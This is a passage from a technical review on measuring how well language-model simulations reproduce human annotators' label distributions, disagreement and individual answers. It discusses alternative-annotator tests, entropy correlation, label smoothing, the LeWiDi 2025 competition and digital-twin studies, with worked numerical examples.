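Another approach tests whether a model agrees with a group of annotators as well as the group's own members do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed such a test for researchers who want to replace human annotators with a model. It needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items.

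The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it compares the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model's label to the share who agree with the left-out annotator's label. It then calculates the percentage of items on which each did at least as well as the other. The model beats the annotator if its percentage is significantly higher than the annotator's percentage minus a margin. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple tests.

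The margin accounts for models being cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. With a margin of 0.2, a model that does at least as well as an expert on 65% of items can beat that expert, even if the expert does at least as well as the model on 80%. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models on ten datasets, almost all passed with a margin above 0.3 and almost none with a margin below 0.05.

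A model can pass this test without reproducing any disagreement. Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ema labelled the comment about voting 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. Suppose the model answers 1, "not harmful". If Chloe is left out, two of the remaining four annotators agree with the model and none agrees with her. The same is true if Dev or Ema is left out. If Ana or Ben is left out, the model ties with them because it gives the same label they did. The model therefore does at least as well as every annotator, even though three of the five found some harm in the comment.

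Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their test always gives the majority label or, on a numerical scale, the average rating. The test therefore suits someone who needs one good label per item, but it cannot show that simulated annotators disagree with each other the way humans do.

One of their datasets suggests that a model may score well just by giving the most common rating. Experts rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5 and gave a 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly fives, and it did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 87% of items. The other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on about 45% of items. Across all four qualities the experts rated, the correlation between Mistral's ratings and theirs was only 0.12.

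The test also requires the same annotators to label all the items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and a few human labels for each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and measures how much the agreement among the labels changes. By default, the model passes if it is sufficiently certain that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. For example, if agreement among three humans is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, it can fall no lower than 0.56. In experiments with 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed, and 95 passed with each model's best prompt.

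Omar and colleagues chose a non-inferiority test, which a model passes if it is not much worse than a human. An equivalence test would also reject a model that raises agreement above the human level. They argue that higher agreement is welcome when the goal is a single reliable label. It is a fault in simulating annotators, however, because the simulated panel would agree more than the real one. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not suit studies of disagreement, and that a model can pass while failing to match a smaller group of annotators.

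### Trivial baselines

Human baselines show how good a score could be, and trivial baselines show how good it can get without any real simulation. The uniform guess from the previous section is the simplest trivial baseline, but it is often too easy to beat.

The parliamentary study shuffled the models' predictions across passages, which keeps the frequency of each label but removes any connection with the text. The resulting Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.69 on the fine-grained labels, far above the ensemble's 0.39, so the ensemble's predictions depended on each passage's content. Part of the ensemble's advantage over single models (0.47 to 0.50) may come simply from having three votes, which can be split between labels, unlike a single vote.

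A more demanding baseline pools the human answers from all the conditions of an experiment and predicts that distribution every time. It has a realistic spread but no information about any particular condition. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it on an unpublished Korean survey from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Fifty-two people considered buying instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift with one of three brands. They said whether they would buy any noodles, which brand and how many packs. Ten models imitated each respondent five times under every promotion.

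| | Whether to buy (Jensen-Shannon) | Brand (Jensen-Shannon) | Number of packs (Wasserstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled human answers | 0.001 | 0.074 | 0.641 |
| Best model | 0.003 | 0.014 | 1.467 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.024 | 0.075 | 1.968 |
| Everyone gives the average or most common answer | 0.000 | 0.216 | 2.665 |
| Uniform guess | 0.209 | 0.109 | 4.623 |

On the number of packs, even the best model was more than twice as far from the humans' answers as the pooled answers were. All ten models beat the uniform guess, so a study with only that baseline would have reported success. Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to the average number of packs and was roughly right about it, but it misjudged how much people vary, and its Wasserstein distance was 1.810.

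The first column shows why a small distance can be meaningless. About 95% of the human answers favoured buying something, and four models that output yes every time had a divergence of only 0.025. The models did much better on brands, where five of the ten beat the pooled answers. Moon and colleagues suggest that the link between a promotion and a brand is explicit in the prompt and familiar from the training data.

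They also point out that the promotions changed people's answers only modestly, which makes the pooled baseline unusually hard to beat. In an experiment with stronger effects, a distribution that ignores the conditions would do worse. The baseline also has an advantage because it includes the answers it is supposed to predict. Leaving out the promotion being predicted would remove only part of this advantage, since the same 52 people answered under every promotion.

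## Whether the simulation disagrees on the items that divide people

The pooled answers in the noodle survey had a realistic spread, but the spread was the same for every promotion. Simulated annotators may similarly disagree about as much as humans do on average, but disagree just as much on comments that everyone sees alike as on comments that divide people. This matters most when someone uses a simulator to find contested items, for instance to decide which comments a person should review.

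### Entropy gap, variance ratio and entropy correlation

The entropy gap of an item is the entropy of its simulated labels minus the entropy of its human labels. A positive gap means the simulated labels disagree too much. The average gap over all items shows whether the simulated labels disagree too much or too little overall, but positive and negative gaps cancel. The average absolute gap shows how large the gap is on a typical item.

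The variance ratio is the simulated variance divided by the human variance, and should ideally be 1. On the comment about voting, it is 0.89 for simulator A, 1.07 for B and 0.51 for C, which never uses the label "very harmful". If all humans agree on an item, their variance is zero and the ratio is infinite or undefined. Averaging the simulated and human variances over items before dividing is safer.

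Entropy correlation is the correlation, across items, between the entropy of the human labels and the entropy of the simulated labels. It is high when the simulated annotators disagree most on the items where humans disagree most. Some studies correlate the entropies themselves (Pearson) and others correlate their ranks (Spearman).

Suppose there are two comments, one that nobody finds toxic and one that half of people find toxic. Simulator D labels each comment toxic 11% of the time. Simulator E labels the contested comment toxic 11% of the time and never labels the other one toxic.

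| | Humans | Simulator D | Simulator E |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Toxic", clear comment | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| "Toxic", contested comment | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| Entropy, clear comment (bits) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Entropy, contested comment (bits) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average entropy (bits) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ratio of average variances | | 0.78 | 0.39 |

Simulator D has the right average entropy because its gaps of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel, but its labels don't show which comment is contested. Its entropy correlation is undefined because its entropy is the same for both comments. Over many items, with small random differences in its entropy, the correlation would be close to zero. Simulator E produces only half the human entropy on average, but its entropy correlation is 1 because it disagrees on the same comment that humans do.

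Entropy correlation therefore has to be paired with a distance measure. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni et al., 2026) gives an example in which the two conflict. Suppose 33% of humans say yes to one item and 40% to another. A model that predicts 40% and 33% is off by 7 points on each item but reverses their order. A model that predicts 15% and 40% is off by 9 points on average but correctly ranks the second item as more contested.

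### Training on real label shares

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested whether a model needs real human disagreement to learn which items are contested, or whether making it less confident about every item is enough. The models are fine-tuned classifiers, not persona simulators. Each reads an item and outputs a probability for every label, so a single model represents the whole group of annotators.

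Kohli used 3,113 ChaosNLI items, each with three possible labels and 100 annotators. The models were trained on 2,179 items and tested on 467 others. The main model was DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters that had already been trained on natural language inference.

Kohli compared training on the majority label alone, on the real label shares from the 100 annotators, and on smoothed labels. Label smoothing takes a fixed fraction α from the majority label and divides it equally among all the labels. With α = 0.3, the target for every item is 0.8 for the majority label and 0.1 for each of the other two. Smoothing needs no extra annotators, but it gives every item's target the same entropy.

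| Training target | Accuracy on majority label | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 77.4% | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Real label shares | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing reduced the divergence by up to 23% but did not improve entropy correlation, which stayed between 0.446 and 0.489 at all five strengths Kohli tried. Accuracy barely changed, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden the drop in divergence. Even the model trained on majority labels had a correlation of 0.487, presumably because classifiers tend to be less confident on difficult items.

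Dividing the test items into thirds by human entropy shows what smoothing does. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence for each third.

| Training target | Least contested | Middle | Most contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Real label shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

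Heavy smoothing does better than the real shares on the most contested items, where people are split fairly evenly, but its divergence is more than twice as high on the least contested items. This is the same problem simulator D has, but in a trained model.

Testing on the same annotators could give the model trained on label shares an unfair advantage, so Kohli trained on the labels of 80 annotators and tested against the other 20. The entropy correlation was 0.577 with real shares and at most 0.417 with smoothing. The gap was larger with RoBERTa, another small model, at 0.615 against at most 0.366. Rescaling a model's confidence by one factor for all items did not close the gap either.

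### How many annotators each measure needs

Kohli then trained models on label shares from random subsets of the annotators. The table shows how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100 annotators' label shares each subset achieved.

| Annotators per item | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
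| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The divergence levels off at about 10 annotators, while the correlation takes 20 to 50, depending on the random starting point of training. According to Kohli, this is because the divergence depends mostly on the majority label's share, which a few annotators can estimate well, whereas entropy also depends on the shares of the less common labels.

That cannot be the whole reason, because the gap remained when Kohli repeated the experiment on 990 chatbot conversations from DICES with only two labels, safe and unsafe, where the majority share determines the entropy. Three annotators still produced 90% of the improvement in divergence but only 62% of the improvement in correlation. Part of the explanation may be that divergence improves when a model just becomes less confident. On ChaosNLI, smoothing with no additional annotators produced 57% of the total improvement in divergence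 and almost none of the improvement in correlation.

The thresholds are rough. Kohli used all 100 annotators to decide when to stop training, so a project with only 10 might do somewhat worse. The experiment also held the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show whether a limited budget is better spent on more items or more annotators per item.

Small annotator panels make it harder to test a simulator. In Kohli's data, the entropy of 3 annotators' labels correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with 10 annotators and 0.85 with 20. A simulator that reproduced the 100-person entropies perfectly would therefore score about 0.44 against panels of three. Most of the ChaosNLI items were selected because annotators had disagreed about them, so this limit is probably higher in datasets whose items range from unanimous to evenly split. Still, most datasets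 have three to five annotators per item, and a low entropy correlation on them is partly due to the small panels.

### Language models asked to predict disagreement

Ni and colleagues tested language models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on yes/no questions about hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They correlated the variances p(1 − p) instead of the entropies, which serves the same purpose. The prompts included the original annotation guidelines and told the models to consider why people might disagree.

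The table gives the average correlation over the five model sizes on 1,000 randomly chosen items per dataset. For each item, the models output an estimate of the share of annotators who would say yes. The "reasoning-trained" models are DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives, trained to write long chains of reasoning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The ordinary models come from the same base models. The last column gives results for a small DeBERTa model fine-tuned on thousands of human label shares.

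| Question | Ordinary, direct answer | Ordinary, reasons first | Reasoning-trained | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful answer | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.020 |
| Hate speech | 0.362 | 0.363 | 0.374 | 0.554 |
| Positive emotion | 0.183 | 0.192 | 0.236 | 0.336 |
| Negative emotion | 0.337 | 0.329 | 0.331 | 0.530 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.096 | 0.116 | 0.121 | 0.289 |

The language models found contested items better than chance, but the much smaller fine-tuned model did clearly better on four of the five questions. On helpfulness, the fine-tuned model found almost none, so training on human labels doesn't guarantee that a model can find contested items.

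Ni and colleagues conclude that reasoning training harms the prediction of disagreement, based on up to 200 items per dataset on which at least a third of annotators opposed the majority. On these items, reasoning-trained models came closer to the human share than ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. On the random items, reasoning-trained models had the higher variance correlation in 40% of comparisons, which was not a significant difference. Reasoning training therefore makes models worse at predicting how much annotators disagree on contested items, but there is little sign that it makes them worse at finding those items.

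Ordinary models came closer to the human share on contested items in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned first, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the cause. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the guideline, as if every annotator would apply it identically, while V3's focused on annotators' different backgrounds. Training on problems with one correct answer may encourage R1's focus on the guideline.

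Chen and colleagues found that reasoning usually brings label shares closer to human ones on ChaosNLI. This is compatible with Ni and colleagues' result, because Chen and colleagues compared the same model before and after reasoning, whereas Ni and colleagues compared models with different training. Chen and colleagues also inserted each model's written reasoning into the other models, and found that the reasoning decides the top answer while the spread over the labels depends mostly on the model that gives the final answer. On MNLI, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in Jensen-Shannon divergence. The choice of final model accounted for 83% of the variation in divergence.

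### Emotion labels and personal stories

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* used newer models and the full list of 28 emotion labels. Three to five people had labelled each of 2,000 Reddit comments, and each language model labelled every comment 40 times, at four temperatures.

| Model | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
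| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.299 | 0.471 |

Qwen3-8B has a much lower divergence from the human labels than the other three general-purpose models, but its entropy correlation is almost the same as theirs, so it is not much better at identifying the comments that divide people. The paper attributes the lower divergence to cautious answers. Qwen3-8B chose "neutral" more often than people did and avoided large errors.

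The small number of annotators limits all these correlations, but it can't explain the general-purpose models' low scores, since RoBERTa reached 0.471 against the same human labels. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered GPT-5.4-mini's divergence from 0.575 to 0.554 and left its entropy correlation at about 0.21. The same change raised Qwen3-8B's entropy correlation from 0.114 to 0.210.

The study's entropy scores may partly reflect how many emotions a comment expresses rather than disagreement, because the prompt let the models choose more than one per comment. At a temperature of zero, repeated answers should be nearly identical, so most of the entropy there must come from answers that list several emotions. A comment that is plainly both sad and angry therefore has high entropy even if every answer is the same.

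*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) came closer to simulating individual annotators. Five readers rated each of 500 personal stories on 22 questions about how the narrator saw the situation, such as how urgent it was and who could control it. For each story, the researchers ranked the 22 questions by how much the readers' ratings varied, and again by how much a model's ratings varied. Comparing the two rankings shows whether the model's ratings vary most on the questions that divide readers of a given story, but not whether they vary most on the stories that divide readers.

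The study tested four open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters in four ways. The table gives the average rank correlations. The personas described readers' demographics and personality traits. The supplied reasoning was a written account of how the narrator might see the situation.

| Model | Repeated sampling | With personas | With supplied reasoning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.204 | 0.223 | 0.271 | 0.282 |
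| PsyLLM | 0.080 | 0.031 | 0.230 | 0.136 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.087 | −0.061 | 0.127 | 0.018 |
| EmoLlama | −0.063 | −0.089 | −0.119 | −0.118 |

Personas lowered the correlation for three of the four models. Even in the best case, the question with the most varied simulated ratings matched the question that most divided readers in only 8.6% of stories, compared with 4.5% for a random guess. Sun and colleagues describe these results as close to chance. That description fits most of the models, although Qwen did consistently somewhat better. The variance of five ratings is also a noisy target, and they did not run this test on their strongest models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

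A simulation can also get better at identifying which items divide people while getting worse at matching how much they disagree. Supplying reasoning raised Qwen's rank correlation from 0.204 to 0.271, but increased its average error in the spread of ratings from 0.816 to 0.875.

### Disagreement between different models

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. They took yes/no coding tasks, such as deciding whether a speech presents climate change as a security threat, from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled every text using the same instructions.

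The models disagreed more, both with the humans and with each other, on texts that divided the humans. In the seven studies where the three humans agreed most, the models matched a human coder on about 89% of texts when the other two humans agreed with each other, and on 66% when they did not. In the same studies, the entropy of the 13 models' labels averaged 0.178 bits on texts where all three humans agreed and 0.551 bits on the others. In the other seven studies, the entropy averaged 0.201 and 0.533 bits, respectively.

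This is compatible with the weak correlations in the other studies, because most of those studies measure the spread of one model's answers, while this one measures the spread across 13 models. Nakamura and colleagues also ran seven of the models ten times each at a temperature of 1 and recorded how many texts changed label at least once.

| Model | Humans agree | Humans split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
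| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. If the percentages cover all 1,400 texts together, they correspond to correlations of 0.33 for GPT-OSS, 0.21 for Llama, 0.15 for Qwen2.5 14B and less than 0.05 for the rest. For the panel of 13 models, the averages imply an entropy correlation of at least 0.35, because entropy on a yes/no question cannot exceed 1 bit, which limits how much it can vary between texts. Single models therefore do about as badly here as in the emotion study, and the panel does better.

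Changing the prompt was more informative than repeating it. When the researchers gave the same seven models 64 versions of the instructions, all except Mistral changed their answers significantly more on texts that the human annotators disagreed on.

The type of disagreement may matter too. The three human coders were doctoral students with similar training who applied a written definition, so they probably disagreed mostly because the text or the definition was unclear. Rewriting the instructions for one study raised agreement among them from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unclear wording can make labeling harder for both people and models, but people also disagree about hate speech because of their values and experiences, which a model cannot infer from the text.

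Disagreement between models is therefore a reasonable way to choose which texts people should review, but the models' label shares may still not match the human ones. When Li and colleagues combined 32 models on ChaosNLI, the resulting label shares matched the human ones poorly.

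## Individual-level accuracy

A simulator may correctly predict that a comment will divide its readers but fail to predict which readers will object. Individual-level accuracy tests whether it matches individual readers' labels by comparing the human and simulated tables cell by cell.

### Error rate and absolute distance

Besides label distributions, systems in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition had to predict the label that each annotator gave. Leonardelli and colleagues scored this second task with two measures. For labels without an order, the error rate on an item is the share of annotators whose label the system gets wrong. For ratings, they used the normalised absolute distance:

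NAD = (1/a) Σ |t − p| / s

Here a is the number of annotators who rated the item, t is an annotator's rating, p is the prediction for that annotator, and s is the length of the scale. The sum is over annotators, and the final score is the average over items. A perfect score is 0.

On the comment about voting, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ema gave ratings of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, while their simulated counterparts gave 1, 3, 1, 4 and 2. Four of the five simulated labels are wrong, so the error rate is 0.8. The errors total six steps on a scale that spans three, so the normalised absolute distance is 6/(5 × 3) = 0.4. The simulated ratings have the same distribution as the human ones, but a simulator that predicted a 2 for all five people would have a lower distance of 0.33.

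The organisers compared the systems with random labels and with a baseline that always gives the most frequent label in the training data.

| Task | Random labels | Most frequent label | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (error rate) | 0.499 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Textual inference (error rate) | 0.497 | 0.345 | 0.124 |
| Sarcasm (absolute distance) | 0.352 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Paraphrase (absolute distance) | 0.367 | 0.362 | 0.080 |

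On irony, the best system removed only about 9% of the baseline's errors, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. The gains on textual inference and paraphrase were much larger. In those datasets, the same four annotators labelled the items and explained their labels in writing, so a system could learn from 350 to 400 training labels per person, whereas the irony data came from 506 annotators. In all four datasets, every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so the results do not measure how well a system would predict a new person's labels.

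*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the overall winner. The system fills a language model's prompt with an annotator's earlier labels, about 16 for irony, and predicts that annotator's next label. These past labels were much more informative than the annotator's age, gender or nationality. On irony, removing demographic details raised the error rate from 0.289 to 0.295, while showing only one earlier label raised it to 0.305. On paraphrase, removing demographic details raised the distance only slightly, from 0.119 to 0.122, while showing only one earlier label almost doubled it, to 0.216.

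Teams ranked similarly on the two tasks, and the top four finished in the same order on both. This is partly because the top three systems obtained their distributions by combining their predictions for individual annotators. Success on one task doesn't guarantee success on the other. On irony, the BoN Appetit team's distributions beat the most-frequent baseline, with a Manhattan distance of 0.466 against 0.518, but its labels for individuals had an error rate of 0.414, against the baseline's 0.316.

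### Why accuracy can favour the wrong simulator

Individual-level accuracy can be higher for a simulator that never predicts the minority label than for one that reproduces the human label distribution. Suppose 60% of annotators call a comment toxic and 40% do not. A simulator that answers "toxic" for everyone matches 60% of them. A simulator that answers "toxic" for each person with probability 0.6 reproduces the human distribution, but its expected accuracy is only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

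Always giving the most common label matches a share of annotators equal to the largest p, while faithful sampling matches Σ p², which can never be larger. On the comment about voting, the two figures are 0.40 and 0.28. Absolute distance also favors giving everyone the same answer over faithful sampling, but the best single answer is the median. Giving everyone a 2 on that comment produces an average distance of 0.33, compared with 0.43 for faithful sampling.

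The conflict disappears if a simulator can tell annotators apart. One that correctly identified the 60% who object would match every annotator and reproduce the split. Most simulators cannot do this, so their developers must choose which score to optimise. Sorensen and Choi's system computes a probability for every label each annotator could give. For the individual task, they submitted the most probable label or, for ratings, the median, because these minimise the expected error. For the distribution of irony labels, they averaged the probabilities instead. Keeping only the single labels would lose much of the disagreement the system predicted.

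### Is one answer a random draw?

Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, extend this argument from groups to single people. They assume the same person might answer the same question differently on another occasion, so a recorded answer is one random draw from that person's distribution. The ideal simulator reproduces this distribution, but accuracy measures only whether its most probable answer matches the recorded one.

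Suppose a person would choose among three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One simulator reproduces these probabilities exactly, and another always gives the first answer. Accuracy uses only each simulator's most probable answer, so the two always tie, even though the second has a total variation distance of 0.5 from the truth. A third simulator always gives the second answer. If the person happened to choose that answer in the survey, this simulator scores higher than the perfect one. If the person chose the third answer, all three score zero.

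Averaging over many such questions corrects the reversal, because the perfect simulator's top answer would match 50% of the time and the third simulator's only 30%. Averaging doesn't break the tie between the perfect simulator and the one that always gives the most likely answer.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the minimum error from always giving one answer grows as a person's answers become more varied. With K options (at least three) and answers whose entropy is H bits, the total variation distance is at least (H − 1)/log₂(K − 1). If the distribution for the comment about voting described one person, this minimum would be 0.58. The actual distance for a simulator that always answers "not harmful" is 0.60.

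Wang and colleagues measured such distributions by asking 193 annotators to divide probability balls among the options of 100 subjective questions. They then trained a language model on a single answer per person and question. Replacing each answer with the pooled answers of similar people reduced the total variation distance between the model's distributions and the annotators' allocations by 31% compared with ordinary training. However, dividing balls among options differs from answering repeatedly, because a person torn between two answers could still choose the same one every time. Pooling also mixes randomness within a person with stable differences between similar people.

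Asking people the same questions twice tests the premise more directly. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 American adults repeat a survey after two weeks. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. On yes/no questions, they did so 88.4% of the time. If each answer were an independent draw and everyone were equally consistent, people would have to choose their preferred yes/no answer about 94% of the time to produce 88.4% agreement. That is far from an even split, although some participants may have been consistent because they remembered their first answers.

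Annotation may be noisier. Abercrombie and colleagues found that 25% of labels were inconsistent, which for questions with two labels would imply that annotators choose their preferred label about 85% of the time. In Park and colleagues' economic games, which involved real money, participants repeated only 53% of their choices two weeks later. Wang and colleagues are right that a recorded answer is partly random, but the amount of randomness varies a lot between tasks.

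Researchers can reward honest uncertainty by scoring probabilities instead of single answers, without asking anyone to label an item twice. The Brier score is the sum over labels of (q − o)², where q is the predicted probability, and o is 1 for the label the person chose and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. In the 60/40 example, predicting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives an average score of 0.48, while predicting "toxic" with certainty gives 0.80. Accuracy ranks these two predictions in the opposite order.

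Park and colleagues compared simulations of 200 participants with a forecast that used the sample's answer distribution for every participant. Simulations based only on demographics had a Brier score 3% lower than this forecast's. The reduction was 21% for simulations based on interviews and 28% for those based on interviews and survey answers.

### Subtracting the average answer

Accuracy can also be high because the items themselves are easy to predict. Ahn, Mao and Lee address this in *Item-Mean Surrogates* by subtracting each item's average human answer from both the human and the simulated answers, then computing the squared correlation between the remainders over all people and items. A simulator that gives everyone the same answer to an item explains none of the differences between people's answers to that item, however accurate it is on average.

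In the first section's table of three comments, for example, the human and simulated labels correlate at 0.45 across the 15 cells, because both rate the third comment "very harmful" throughout. Subtracting each comment's average human label (2.2, 2.4 and 4) reduces the correlation to exactly zero. The simulator predicts which comment is most harmful but not which annotators rate more severely.

Ahn and colleagues applied the method to four datasets. Two involve digital twins, which are simulated people each built from detailed records of one real person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of people from the same group on 19 new studies, together called a megastudy. The other two datasets are a survey about the 2016 American election and SocSci210,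 a collection of social science experiments.

The table also gives the accuracy of an item-mean baseline, which predicts each person's answer to a question as the average of other people's answers to it. Accuracy is on a scale of 0 to 100, but its exact definition differs between rows.

| Data | Model | Squared correlation of deviations | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
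| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The baseline scored higher than the models in all four datasets without using any information about the person. Like the pooled answers in the noodle survey, it needs human answers to the same question, but a score below it is still not evidence that a simulator imitates individuals. The models predicted a little of how people differ, but probably scored lower because their predictions of the averages were also inaccurate. In the megastudy, GPT-4.1's average answer to a question was typically 8.6 points away from the human average on a scale of 0 to 100.

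Ahn and colleagues tested whether the squared correlations are small because the deviations are mostly random. They used 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart, and found that 61.2% of the variance in the deviations was stable between the two occasions. The model's 5.3% is therefore about 9% of what a perfect predictor could explain.

Most of the stable variance in the surveys comes from people's reactions to particular questions, which account for 54.8 percentage points of the variance, compared with 6.4 for general tendencies. For example, Ema has a general tendency if she rates most comments as more harmful than other people do, but she is reacting to particular items if she is severe only about comments on voting. The model recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the particular reactions. People's own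 earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the particular reactions, so these reactions are fairly predictable.

A persona can help predict a person's particular reaction to a question only if it contains something relevant to that question. Predicting these reactions explained 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 other questions, although people's answers to those were about as stable.

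Ridge regression, a simple statistical model, predicted the deviations better than the language models did from the same records. Its squared correlation was 15.4% for Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% for the megastudy, two to three times the language models' figures. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to each question, but its results show that the records contain information the language models did not use, so missing information does not fully explain the language models' errors.

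Adding detail to the persona improved accuracy somewhat. In the megastudy, GPT-4.1's squared correlation rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full records. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached 2.2% to 3.4%.

Fine-tuning produced a misleading improvement. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier survey answers, and Ahn and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original on the megastudy's questions.

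| | GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, compared with humans | 63% | 93% |
| Correlation between simulated and human averages | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Variance explained through particular reactions (percentage points) | 4.3 | 1.7 |

The fine-tuned model's simulated responses varied almost as much as people's do, but the added variation was only weakly related to the people it imitated. A variance ratio alone would have made fine-tuning look very successful. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning reduced the last figure even further, from 5.7 to 0.5 points.

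### The digital-twin megastudy

Peng and colleagues collected answers on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, from 1,784 people and their simulated twins. To measure accuracy, they divided the absolute difference between a person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from one. This equals one minus the competition's normalised absolute distance. For each outcome, they also computed the correlation across people between human and simulated answers.

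| Prediction | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full records | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers score. Using the hundreds of questions in the full records instead of 14 demographic facts improved accuracy by only 0.002, which was not significant, but raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197.

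Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference between accuracy and correlation with two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins based on full records might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, so both pairs of twins are equally accurate, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. In one of their studies, using full records raised the correlation on this question from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

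*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions left out of the personas. The best accuracy was 78.8%, only about four percentage points above the megastudy's, while the best correlation was 0.59, about three times the megastudy's. The two studies used different questions, so these differences don't show that the twins were better built. They do show that accuracy may change little when the correlation changes a lot. Letting the models reason before answering also raised the correlation without affecting accuracy.

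Per-item correlations can still reflect factors other than knowledge of the person. The empty persona in the megastudy reached a correlation of 0.080, although its prompt contained no information about individuals. Participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and the version affected the answers of both people and twins. Computing the correlation separately for each version would remove this effect.

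### Accuracy compared with people's own consistency

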